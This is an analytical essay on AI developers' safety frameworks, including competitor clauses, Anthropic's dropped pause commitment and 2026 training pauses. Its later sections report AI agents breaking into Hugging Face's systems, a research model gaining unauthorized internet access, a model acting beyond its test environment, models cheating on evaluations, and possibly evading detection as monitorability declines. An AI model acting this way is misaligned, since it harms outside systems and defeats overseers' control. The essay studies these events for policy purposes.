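Suppose a company that waives alone gets 4, perhaps because it releases its model first and wins most of the customers. Waiving then brings it 4 instead of 3 if its rival keeps the safeguard, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival also waives. Waiving is better in either case, so both companies waive, even if neither is careless or dishonest. Each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would have got if both had kept their safeguards.

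Now suppose a company that waives its safeguard while its rival keeps its own gets only 2, perhaps because some customers leave. Each company then does better by doing what it expects its rival to do. Let *p* be the probability that the rival keeps its safeguard. Keeping is worth 3*p* on average and waiving is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so keeping is better whenever *p* is more than one half. For example, keeping is worth 1.8 and waiving 1.6 when *p* is 60 percent, but at 40 percent keeping is worth 1.2 and waiving 1.4.

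In this version, the outcome depends on what each company believes about the other, so it matters a great deal how much they can see of each other's conduct. Even a false rumor that a rival had cut its testing could lead both companies to drop their safeguards, while a credible audit could keep those safeguards in place.

A clause that permits weakening may make a company more willing to adopt safeguards in the first place, because it lets the company escape the 0 that it would get as the only one with them. But publishing the clause also reminds its rival that the safeguards may not last. If the rival's estimate of the chance that the company will keep them falls from 55 to 45 percent, the rival will waive its own. OpenAI's promises to confirm the facts and acknowledge any change should limit this effect, because the rival would expect a public announcement before OpenAI weakened its safeguards.

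In the version where a company that waives alone gets 4, a permission to weaken doesn't remove the temptation to go first, but a believable promise to match could. Suppose one company will keep its safeguard if its rival does and waive if its rival waives. The rival can no longer get 4 by waiving alone. It gets 3 if it keeps its safeguard and 1 if it waives, so it keeps it. Anthropic's promise to match competitors with strong safety measures has this form. In a two-company game, one such promise would be enough, provided the rival believes it and Anthropic gives up the extra profit it could make by waiving alone.

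A company that waives may also get a head start before its rival notices. Suppose each round has a 50 percent chance of being followed by another, and each company waives permanently once it discovers that the other has waived. A company that always keeps its safeguard can expect 3 points a round for an average of two rounds, or 6 points. One that waives at once gets 4 in the first round and can expect a total of 1 from later rounds, so keeping is better, by 6 points to 5. But if its rival takes one extra round to notice, the company that waives can expect 4 + 2 + 0.5 = 6.5, and waiving is better. Waiving is also better with immediate detection if the chance of another round is below one third. A company that expected the next model to settle the contest would therefore have little reason to keep its safeguard.

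### Whether matching a weaker rival is harmless

Companies defend permissive clauses by arguing that their own safeguards do little good if an attacker can use someone else's model. The argument is reasonable up to a point, since a terrorist who could already get full instructions from one model wouldn't gain much from a second model that offered the same ones.

Williams and colleagues list conditions that would have to hold. The terrorist would have to know about the unprotected model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models instead of one. They consider the last condition unlikely because models have different strengths. A terrorist might also use a well-known model without knowing that a less famous one was more dangerous, and would then benefit if the well-known model's developer lowered its safeguards.

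The argument is weaker for harms that don't depend on an attacker choosing between models. If a model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, the harm grows with the number of users, whatever other companies do. And if each of two models has an independent 1 percent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2 percent. Google leaves rivals' safeguards out of its list for misalignment, which is consistent with this reasoning and gives some support to the view that frameworks differ by design.

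Even where the argument holds, a company may not be able to tell. It would have to show that the rival's model is dangerous, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would make little difference. In May 2025, Anthropic couldn't determine whether its own model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, and it knows far less about other companies' models. A company under commercial pressure is also likely to overrate its own safeguards and underrate its rivals'.

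Other industries use such comparisons differently. Under a principle in European transport regulation, a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, which raises standards because it compares new systems with good ones. Williams and colleagues say it is hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to relax a safety rule because a competitor had caused more deaths.

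Courts might not accept the argument either. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine could say the worker would have become ill without exposure there, but some jurisdictions would still hold every mine liable. An AI company that adopted a safeguard and later dropped it would also find it hard to claim it couldn't have foreseen the danger. The threat of lawsuits might therefore discourage companies from using their permissive clauses, although no company can pay more in damages than it has.

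### Lessons from the market for corporate charters

American lawyers have argued for decades about a similar competition among states to attract incorporations. A US company can incorporate in any state, wherever it does business. It pays fees to that state and follows its law on the relationship between managers and shareholders. Delaware became the favorite of large companies. Justice Brandeis had praised the states as laboratories in 1932, but a year later, dissenting in *Louis K. Liggett Co. v. Lee*, he called their race "one not of diligence but of laxity".

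William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, developed the criticism in *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974). He argued that Delaware's legislature and courts favored managers at the expense of shareholders because managers choose where to incorporate and Delaware wants their fees. Other states then had to loosen their laws or lose companies. Cary called this a "race for the bottom" and proposed federal minimum standards.

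Ralph Winter, a law professor at Yale, replied in *State Law, Shareholder Protection, and the Theory of the Corporation* (1977) that Cary had overlooked the market for shares. If Delaware let managers enrich themselves, investors would pay less for shares in Delaware companies. Those companies would find it harder to raise money, and their low share prices would attract takeovers, in which the managers could lose their jobs. Managers would therefore want a state whose law investors trusted, and competition between states would raise standards.

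The evidence didn't settle the matter. Robert Daines found in *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?* (2001) that investors valued Delaware companies more highly than similar companies elsewhere, as Winter would have predicted. Guhan Subramanian found in *The Disappearing Delaware Effect* (2004) that the difference existed only among small companies, and only until 1996. Lucian Bebchuk had argued in *Federalism and the Corporation* (1992) that competition could work well for some rules and badly for others, particularly those that affect people who have no say in where a company incorporates.

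Bebchuk's point is the most useful one for AI. Winter's mechanism works because the people whom a bad rule would harm can respond by paying less. A bank can pay an AI developer less if the developer's model leaks the bank's data, but most victims of an engineered pandemic would not be the developer's customers. Shareholders would care about the resulting lawsuits only up to the value of their shares. Competition could therefore improve the protections that customers notice while weakening protections against catastrophe.

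Investors can also read Delaware's laws and court decisions before they buy a share. A customer who wanted to reward an AI company for good safeguards against biological weapons would have much less information to judge them by. So even if Winter was right about corporate charters, his argument gives only limited support to the hope that the market will discipline AI developers.

### The best case for a race to the top

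Williams and colleagues, who are generally critical of competitor clauses, also describe ways a company could benefit from stricter standards besides attracting customers and staff. A company that already has strong safeguards will find new regulation easier to comply with and may have more influence over how governments write it. If there is an accident, a good safety record should help protect the company's reputation.

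In the two-company game, rewards like these could reduce the payoff for waiving a safeguard alone from 4 to 2, so that a company that trusts its rival to keep its safeguard would keep its own. A company that leads by example only has to show its rivals that the safeguards are affordable and help create an audience that expects them, without persuading those rivals to be altruistic.

Some practices have spread as this account predicts. An early edition of METR's comparison *Common Elements* found that the first three frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already contained the main elements that governments asked for at Seoul. Google cites Anthropic's and OpenAI's policy updates among the work that informed its current framework.

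Safety cases may be a better example, because they could be burdensome. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Anthropic drew on the method when it revised its policy in October 2024, and Google now requires a safety case for a model that reaches a critical level. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. If OpenAI holds itself to that, missing or inadequate documentation could stop its training. But aviation and nuclear power used safety cases long before AI companies did, so OpenAI may have borrowed the idea from those industries rather than from its rivals.

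A race to the bottom also doesn't easily explain why Google removed the line that made its protocols depend on other companies, only five months after OpenAI added its own clause. But Google kept most of the reasoning behind the line, so the change may have been mainly one of tone.

Most of what has spread is paperwork, and competitor clauses have spread too, but the paperwork may still matter. When a lone waiver gets a payoff of 2, each company's decision depends on what it believes about the other, and a detailed report is one of the few things that could change that belief. It can only do so if rivals trust it, and Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's new reports still rely largely on the company's account of itself.

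The race to the top is also hard to restart once it has stopped. If both companies have waived their safeguards, each gets 1, and the first to restore its safeguard gets 0 until the other follows. Customers who only punish a company for waiving alone can't fix this. Someone would have to raise the first mover's payoff above 1, or get both companies to restore their safeguards at the same time.

OpenAI doesn't seem to think reputation is enough. In October 2026, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for combining collective action among the leading developers with "government interventions that shift incentives". A company might support such measures for selfish reasons, but it would have little need for them if the market already rewarded caution enough.

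### What competition would look like from outside

If competition explains the changes in frameworks, companies should loosen their terms soon after a rival does so or gains on them, and those with the closest competitors should loosen them first. A company with a comfortable lead should be able to keep stricter terms. If the leader weakened its framework with no close rival, something else would have to explain it, such as a change of mind about the risks.

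If competition shapes these frameworks, the terms that slow a company down should weaken before those that only require it to write something. Companies would drop pause commitments early but keep requirements to write reports and appoint officers. They would also be slow to follow a rival that adopted an expensive new safeguard, even if they praised it. Anthropic has promised to match its competitors if they all have strong enough measures, but it would rarely find that they did.

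OpenAI's revision of its Preparedness Framework should directly test whether competition pulls frameworks toward the least demanding terms. If it does, OpenAI would probably keep the permission to adjust its safeguards but relax the conditions, especially the promise to stay more protective than the rival. If OpenAI kept the conditions, or added a promise to match other developers' stronger safeguards, that would count against this explanation.

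Timing alone won't settle whether competition led companies to drop a safeguard, because they may be reacting to the same conditions rather than to one another. A better test would be how they respond to a proposed law requiring the safeguard of every developer. Companies that dropped it only because they feared being the only ones to keep it should have little reason to oppose the law, and some might ask for it. Companies that considered the safeguard useless would presumably resist the requirement even if their rivals had to comply too.

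## Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in February 2026

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its general promise to stop training or releasing models when its safeguards weren't ready. People who think frameworks differ because of policy choices can cite the lessons Anthropic says it had learned, while those who see frameworks as signals can note that Anthropic withdrew the promise just as it was becoming harder to keep. Anthropic also gave its rivals' likely behavior as a reason, as one would expect if competition were weakening developers' commitments.

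### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic put the pause commitment in bold type in its first policy, in 2023. It would stop training if a test showed that a model was close to the next level of danger and the protections against theft weren't ready. Anthropic aimed to have its tests give a warning while a model still had about one-sixth of the effective compute expected to take it to that level. It planned to repeat the tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, so a model should not have passed the dangerous level between two tests. Anthropic also promised to manage its "plans and finances to support a pause".

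In a footnote, Anthropic rejected a version of the argument it would later rely on. It said it might relax the protections on a model if the world's defenses improved, but not because other companies had released dangerous models. If those models posed a catastrophic risk, it wrote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It said it took this position to avoid a race to the bottom.

In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but the detailed rules were milder. If a model needed ASL-3 protections that weren't ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. It would withdraw the model or delete its weights only if those failed, and it expected to do so rarely. It would pause training of equally capable or stronger models until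 ASL-3 security was in place, but could then resume even if safeguards against misuse were unfinished.

Anthropic planned tougher protections, called ASL-4, for models that could substantially help a state's weapons program or dramatically speed up AI research. For AI research at least, these had to include security that could stop state-backed hackers from stealing the model's weights. Anthropic never set out the rest in detail. As part of its original commitment in 2023, it had promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it trained its first ASL-3 model. It dropped that promise in March 2025, almost a year before version 3.0, explaining that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels. In May 2025 it activated ASL-3 protections.

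### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's own plans are fairly modest and consist largely of protections it already had. It moved security at roughly RAND's level 4, which Williams and Freund equate with the old ASL-4 security standard, to the industry list. Anthropic also dropped its threshold for a model that could do an entry-level researcher's job, along with a duty to explain how it had reduced the danger from such a model's own goals to an acceptable level.

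The remaining promises to delay depend on competitors. Anthropic did not add the sentence about strongly considering a pause in other cases until April 2, in version 3.1, an update it described as mostly a clarification.

Anthropic replaced the old commitment with two kinds of document. One is the Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months and which covers all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. In each report, Anthropic has to estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. It also has to disclose any departures from safeguards it described earlier and any safety goals it missed. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. It could therefore publish a report concluding that a model is dangerous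 and release the model anyway.

The other document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists Anthropic's goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One is to become better at breaking its own safeguards than its hundreds of outside bug bounty participants combined. Another is to propose a "regulatory ladder", a set of laws that become stricter as the risk grows. The goals are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic says it will grade its progress publicly and try not to make a goal easier merely because it is failing to reach it.

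Version 3.0 requires outside review of a Risk Report only if a model has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic relied partly on its employees to notice misleading omissions, since all regular staff would see the full report. In July 2026 it limited the full report to at least 200 employees and gave the others a lightly redacted version, because the company was growing and some of the information was very sensitive. This is an ordinary security precaution, but it means fewer people can tell whether the public version is misleading. The Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to ask for an outside review in April, which partly makes up for this.

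### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument was that one company's pause could make the world less safe if less careful developers kept developing AI. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

When Anthropic announced version 3.0, it explained that it had expected the highest levels of protection to be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve alone. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act as well. But the evidence was never clear enough. By the time a long laboratory study of one model was finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic could add safeguards as a precaution, but its own uncertainty was a weak argument for asking everyone else to do the same. Governments had meanwhile become more interested in competitiveness and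 growth.

To show how hard the higher safeguards would be, Anthropic cited RAND's judgment that its security level 5 is "currently not possible". That judgment is less relevant than it looks, because the standard Anthropic moved into its industry recommendations was level 4. Anthropic had, however, warned in version 2.2 that automated AI research might need something stronger than ASL-4 security. Karnofsky argued more directly, saying that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the thresholds for ASL-4 within two years. He saw no way to be secure against states by then without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the company's products enough to have a similar effect. He didn't think Anthropic should do either.

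Karnofsky's other main reason was that the old policy distorted Anthropic's assessments of risk. Suppose the staff thought there was an even chance that a model had crossed an ASL-4 threshold. They couldn't have shown that it was safely below, so the old rules would have required them to treat it as above. If that meant stopping for years, everyone who worked on the assessment would have had a strong reason to find that the model was below the threshold. Karnofsky thought people could write more honestly about risk if their conclusions didn't automatically have such drastic consequences.

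He is probably right about the incentive, but instead of removing the consequence, a developer could let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Pilots with heart conditions also have a reason to hide them, so aviation authorities have doctors examine pilots rather than letting them fly regardless. Anthropic says that no well-established organizations do this kind of review for AI. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could have helped create such organizations by committing to work with them.

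Anthropic could instead have defined ASL-4 so loosely that it could easily comply. It says it rejected this option because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy. That choice deserves some credit, since a weak definition would have been much harder for outsiders to notice than a removed promise.

### How binding the promise had seemed

One could argue that Anthropic broke no promise, because it could always amend its policy or use its competitor clause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz responds mainly with evidence of what Anthropic's employees had told people.

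When a critic complained that the first version of the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic obviously hadn't read it. He quoted the sentence in bold. He also pointed to the promise to define the next set of stopping conditions by the time Anthropic reached ASL-3, which the company dropped in March 2025. Hubinger has since said that he was only explaining what the conditions were, not predicting that they would never change.

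Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast". He says some also told him they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. Anthropic no longer promises to achieve that protection on its own.

These are one critic's recollections of private conversations, but an Anthropic employee, Drake Thomas, largely confirms them. Thomas wrote that much of the first policy's text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, presented the commitments as "much more ironclad" than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgment, including on his own part, and accepted that the policy had helped recruit people who cared about safety. Because Thomas supports version 3.0 and was criticizing his own side, his account is better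 evidence than Habryka's.

Mowshowitz thinks it was better for Anthropic to drop the promise openly than to break it during a release, and he doesn't argue that the company should have kept it no matter what. Even Habryka calls the old policy unworkable. Mowshowitz's complaint is about trust, because the only penalty for breaking a voluntary commitment is that people become angry and stop believing the company. If Anthropic's supporters excuse the change because circumstances were different, that penalty disappears, and nobody has much reason to rely on the next promise. He wants Anthropic to describe its new terms as intentions. He also said he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period even though doing so significantly hurt the company.

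His argument applies to the conditional promises too. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the company was "committed to doing as well or better" if all its competitors were doing the right thing. This promise can influence a rival's decision to keep its own safeguards only if the rival believes it. Rivals will be harder to persuade now that Anthropic has withdrawn another commitment.

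### Why two researchers changed their minds

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organization GovAI, reacted negatively at first and then became more positive. They had worried that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also thought a real pause would have been a credible warning that might have pushed governments to act, whereas a Risk Report with the same conclusion would get much less attention. Chris Painter of METR told TIME that without a clear line to cross, danger could increase gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

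Williams and Freund viewed the decision more favorably when they compared it with the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but by its own account it would then have lost its ability to do safety research. It could also have kept the promise and used the clause about rivals when the time came, but that would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund preferred what Anthropic did, which was to drop the promise, explain why and offer something else. They valued the new reports especially for covering internal models, and noted that Anthropic hadn't lowered any existing protection.

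This conclusion depends largely on how likely one thinks a pause was. Williams and Freund already considered it unlikely, so in their view Anthropic gave up little and added some useful reporting. Someone who had put the chance at one in three would think Anthropic had given up a great deal. Williams and Freund also list promises that Anthropic could have made but didn't, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals or a requirement that the board approve the release of its most capable models. Collective action problems don't explain these omissions, because such promises would hardly have slowed Anthropic down.

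### A lesson, a withdrawn signal or a concession

Some of version 3.0 comes from experience. Karnofsky says the ASL-3 rules got many separate teams to cooperate on blocking dangerous requests, and he doubts they would have done so otherwise. He concluded that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable, and the Roadmap is based on that conclusion. The Risk Reports grew out of a report that Anthropic wrote in May 2025 to justify its ASL-3 safeguards and found useful internally.

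But Anthropic had never paused under the policy, so it hadn't learned that pausing fails, only that it might soon have to pause. It also already knew that the security standard would be hard to meet. In 2023 it had written that complying with higher levels might take technical breakthroughs, and it had offered the pause as the answer to that problem. By May 2025 it was citing RAND's report as guidance. Its expectation that governments would help did change, which is a real lesson about politics but not about which safeguards work.

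Anthropic also did not replace the pause with another way to stop a dangerous model, which was the purpose of the pause that most people cared about. The Roadmap only gives staff a target, and the Risk Reports only inform outsiders about the danger.

Timing is the strongest evidence for the signaling explanation. According to Thomas, Anthropic's staff could read early discussions of something like version 3.0 in January 2025, and Karnofsky says he began pushing for the change that February. Anthropic then published versions 2.1 and 2.2, and version 2.2 still opened by describing the policy as a public commitment. The discussions don't show that Anthropic had already decided to change the policy, and Thomas heard no one declare the old commitments void. Still, for about a year, people deciding whether to join or trust Anthropic were reading a firmer promise than its policy lead wanted to keep.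 Anthropic withdrew the promise when its leaders thought the thresholds with demanding requirements might be only a couple of years away.

However, a company that cared only about appearances could have left the promise in place, and benefited from it, until a model crossed a threshold. Karnofsky wanted to make the change much sooner. Announcing it early brought months of bad publicity that Anthropic could have postponed, perhaps indefinitely. This doesn't prove good faith, since breaking the promise in the middle of a product launch might have hurt its reputation even more. But the early announcement is hard to explain if the promise was only advertising.

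One point in favor of the competitive explanation is that Anthropic agrees with much of it. Semafor quotes an executive's remark to TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But the old competitor clause already covered a rival that went ahead without equivalent safeguards, so anyone who attributes the change purely to competition has to explain why that clause wasn't enough. The new policy gives Anthropic additional freedom mainly when it reaches a threshold slightly ahead of its rivals or can't tell what they have done. In both cases, Anthropic would be protecting its position against something its rivals might do.

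Karnofsky believes some companies not far behind the leaders would see a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity rather than a warning. This matches the version of the two-company game in which a company does best by waiving a safeguard while the other keeps it.

In version 3.0, Anthropic also recommends oversight that would cover its rivals, with third parties deciding whether each relevant developer's safety arguments are good enough. This supports the competitive explanation, although Williams and Freund think Anthropic's lobbying falls short of what its argument implies.

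On balance, expected competition best explains why Anthropic dropped its promise to stop, and experience best explains what it wrote instead. Signaling explains less about the decision than about why so many people thought the promise was firm and why Anthropic was slow to correct them.

### What rivals did between February and July 2026

If Anthropic's change had set off a race to the bottom, its closest competitors should have loosened their own stopping terms soon afterward. At the end of July, OpenAI's main framework still required it to halt development at the Critical level. This is only weak evidence against a race, because OpenAI could already adjust its safeguards if a rival went ahead, and it didn't announce until August that one of its models might be Critical. Keeping the commitment had therefore required little sacrifice.

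Google's April 17 revision strengthened its framework in some respects, adding new tracked levels and recommending higher security. These changes don't commit Google to pausing, but they don't look like an attempt to follow Anthropic in weakening its commitments.

In December 2025, METR recorded Meta's promise to stop development. By mid-2026, the Future of Life Institute counted Meta among four developers that had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Meta may have changed its terms between those dates, or the Institute may have judged the same terms more harshly.

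Williams and Freund hoped that rivals would copy Anthropic's Risk Reports but feared that they would copy only the removal of the pause commitment. In March 2026 they wrote that no other frontier developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way, but Anthropic had made its announcement less than a month earlier, too recently for most companies to have followed. They noted that Anthropic's reports contain much the same information as the quarterly reports required in California and the safety and security reports under the European code. Other companies could therefore produce similar documents because the law requires them, without imitating Anthropic. Google called its October assessment of Gemini 4 Argon a "Safety & Security Report", which suggests that it was following the European code more than Anthropic.

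The order of events can rule out some explanations. OpenAI's competitor clause of April 2025 can't have started Anthropic's rethinking, which was under way by February 2025. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon came to a head in the same month as version 3.0, but Thomas says drafts close to the final text had been circulating for at least three months, so the dispute probably didn't shape the content.

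The order of events is much less useful for showing that one caused another. Anthropic and OpenAI loosened their terms alternately between October 2024 and February 2026, but this doesn't establish that either company was responding to the other. Similarly, Anthropic added its sentence about considering a pause one day after Mowshowitz published his criticism on April 1. That timing doesn't show that he caused the addition, since the board has to approve any change to the policy.

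Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators. If Google softened its terms a few months later, it might have been acting on a belief its leaders already held. Google's explanation or internal drafts would be better evidence of its motive than the timing.

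## What OpenAI and Anthropic did when their models neared the thresholds

Between July and December 2026, OpenAI rated one of its models Critical for cyberattacks, and Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Both companies also stopped or delayed some training in those months. But most of the pauses followed accidents, and it is hard to find one that a framework clearly required.

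| When | Company | What stopped | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer, for two weeks | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release; a larger run waited until August 28 | The Hugging Face incident and a possible Critical rating for Astra |
| Summer, for several weeks | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models | Two incidents involving unauthorized actions by AI agents |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model gained access to the internet |
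| Announced November 30, until at least January | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | Safety and security concerns, but no particular incident |

### OpenAI's August slowdown

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then decided case by case what else could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

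On August 6, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra, one of its upcoming models. A model is Critical for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. The next day, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing all work on Astra except work that met stricter security requirements.

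Fortune (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level. The dates only partly support the idea that OpenAI slowed down to keep that commitment. On August 18, OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense. If the pause was already over, it had begun by August 4, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. The framework may have had more to do with the delay to the company's largest planned run, which OpenAI held back until August 28.

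OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 and, in the same announcement, judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. The framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, so by the time the rating was official, it no longer required one. OpenAI didn't break its rule, and it arguably did more than the rule required by holding work back while the rating was uncertain. But a company that chooses when to confirm a rating can also time the confirmation so that a clause like this never halts its work.

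OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after the first warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organizations got the model first, and that paying customers and outside developers were to follow within days. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers.

### How good Astra's safeguards were

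In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try again. If each attempt were independent, someone who made five would get past the refusals at least once about 36 percent of the time. They would still have to get past OpenAI's classifiers and, if their account looked risky, closer monitoring.

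OpenAI also tested whether Astra would misbehave without a malicious user. The company gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the Hugging Face incident, along with tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56 percent of tests. Astra never did, and it solved some of the tasks honestly.

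Astra's good behavior is less reassuring because researchers don't know the reason for it. In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup. METR took some comfort from how easy the misbehavior was to see, but warned that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

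Astra's results fit that description closely. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that OpenAI also reported a substantial decline in its ability to monitor the model's reasoning, which its monitors partly rely on. Astra may simply be better behaved, since OpenAI had put a lot of work into its alignment training, but these test results can't rule out the explanation that worried METR.

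### What the slowdown cost OpenAI

OpenAI gave a figure only for monitoring, which it estimates takes compute equal to about 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored (inference is running a model, as opposed to updating it). If monitored work made up 30 percent of everything OpenAI's computers did, monitoring would add 6 percent to the total, not the "fifth of the machine" that Constantin described. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI won't bill customers for the monitoring.

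OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever it trains or tests models at or above GPT-5.6 Sol's level with tools, including models below the Critical level. If the system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This lets staff stop a run without first going through the Safety Advisory Group or the chief executive. OpenAI's announcements attribute the larger decisions, such as releasing Astra, only to "we".

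The delays may have cost less than they seem to. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on September 11 that demand for Astra had strained OpenAI's computing capacity so much that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. At the time, Altman was discussing a pause coordinated with rivals. When chips are that scarce, a company that pauses training can recover part of the cost by using its chips to serve customers.

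According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its restrictions would also hurt some agencies and businesses by stopping them from using Astra to fix their own security flaws.

OpenAI paused training again on September 20, after a research model gained limited access to the internet without permission. It was the second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The immediate reason was again a containment failure. If the model was as capable as Astra, the framework's requirement for adequate safeguards during development would also have justified stopping. OpenAI has since cut frontier training off from the live internet and built a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

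Outsiders had little way to check any of this. OpenAI brought in groups such as the AI safety organization Redwood Research to investigate the Hugging Face incident, but such an investigation doesn't confirm that a training run has stopped.

### Anthropic's summer pause

In the week of OpenAI's August announcement, The Next Web reported that Anthropic saw no need to slow down. About two weeks later, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. The two reports are hard to reconcile unless Anthropic meant that its overall pace hadn't changed, or changed its mind soon afterward.

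The pause followed two incidents that became public in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic found that the model kept treating the environment as a simulation even after it encountered evidence that it was connected to the live internet.

Anthropic responded by cutting off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. It also built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a human. Since April it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, a substantial sacrifice because they could otherwise have worked on products to sell.

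Version 3.4 of the RSP didn't require this pause. Its promises to delay apply only past the AI research threshold, and Anthropic hadn't yet declared that threshold met. The old pause commitment probably wouldn't have required the pause either, because the incidents revealed weaknesses in the environments where companies train and test models, not a new level of danger in the models.

Both companies stopped for a reason their frameworks barely covered. OpenAI more or less acknowledged this in August, when it wrote that it needed a broader approach than its current framework. A useful lesson for legislators is that a framework built around what a model could do for an attacker may barely address what happens if the model escapes during a test.

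### Whether AI research had doubled in speed

Anthropic's AI research threshold, which depends mainly on whether automation has doubled the speed of AI progress, was a more direct test of its framework. In the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic put the speedup at less than twofold. SiliconANGLE noted that Anthropic was less confident than before that it hadn't met the threshold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the private version of the report that it was "plausible" the true figure exceeded two.

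METR read the private version and published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on November 5. It agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which METR treats as an early warning. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from the private report's figures. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold in July.

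The gap between 1.97 and 2 is only 1.5 percent, far smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement. METR also studied Anthropic's progress up to October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the result as Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. That range runs from well short of a doubling to far past one, so someone still has to judge whether a numerical threshold has been met.

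METR's baseline also differs from the one in the RSP, which compares current progress with what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. If AI was already making research 10 percent faster during METR's baseline period, a doubling since then would amount to 2.2 times the unaided rate. Some of the speedup may come from extra staff or computing power rather than AI, but METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of it. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra compared the findings with the RSP and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

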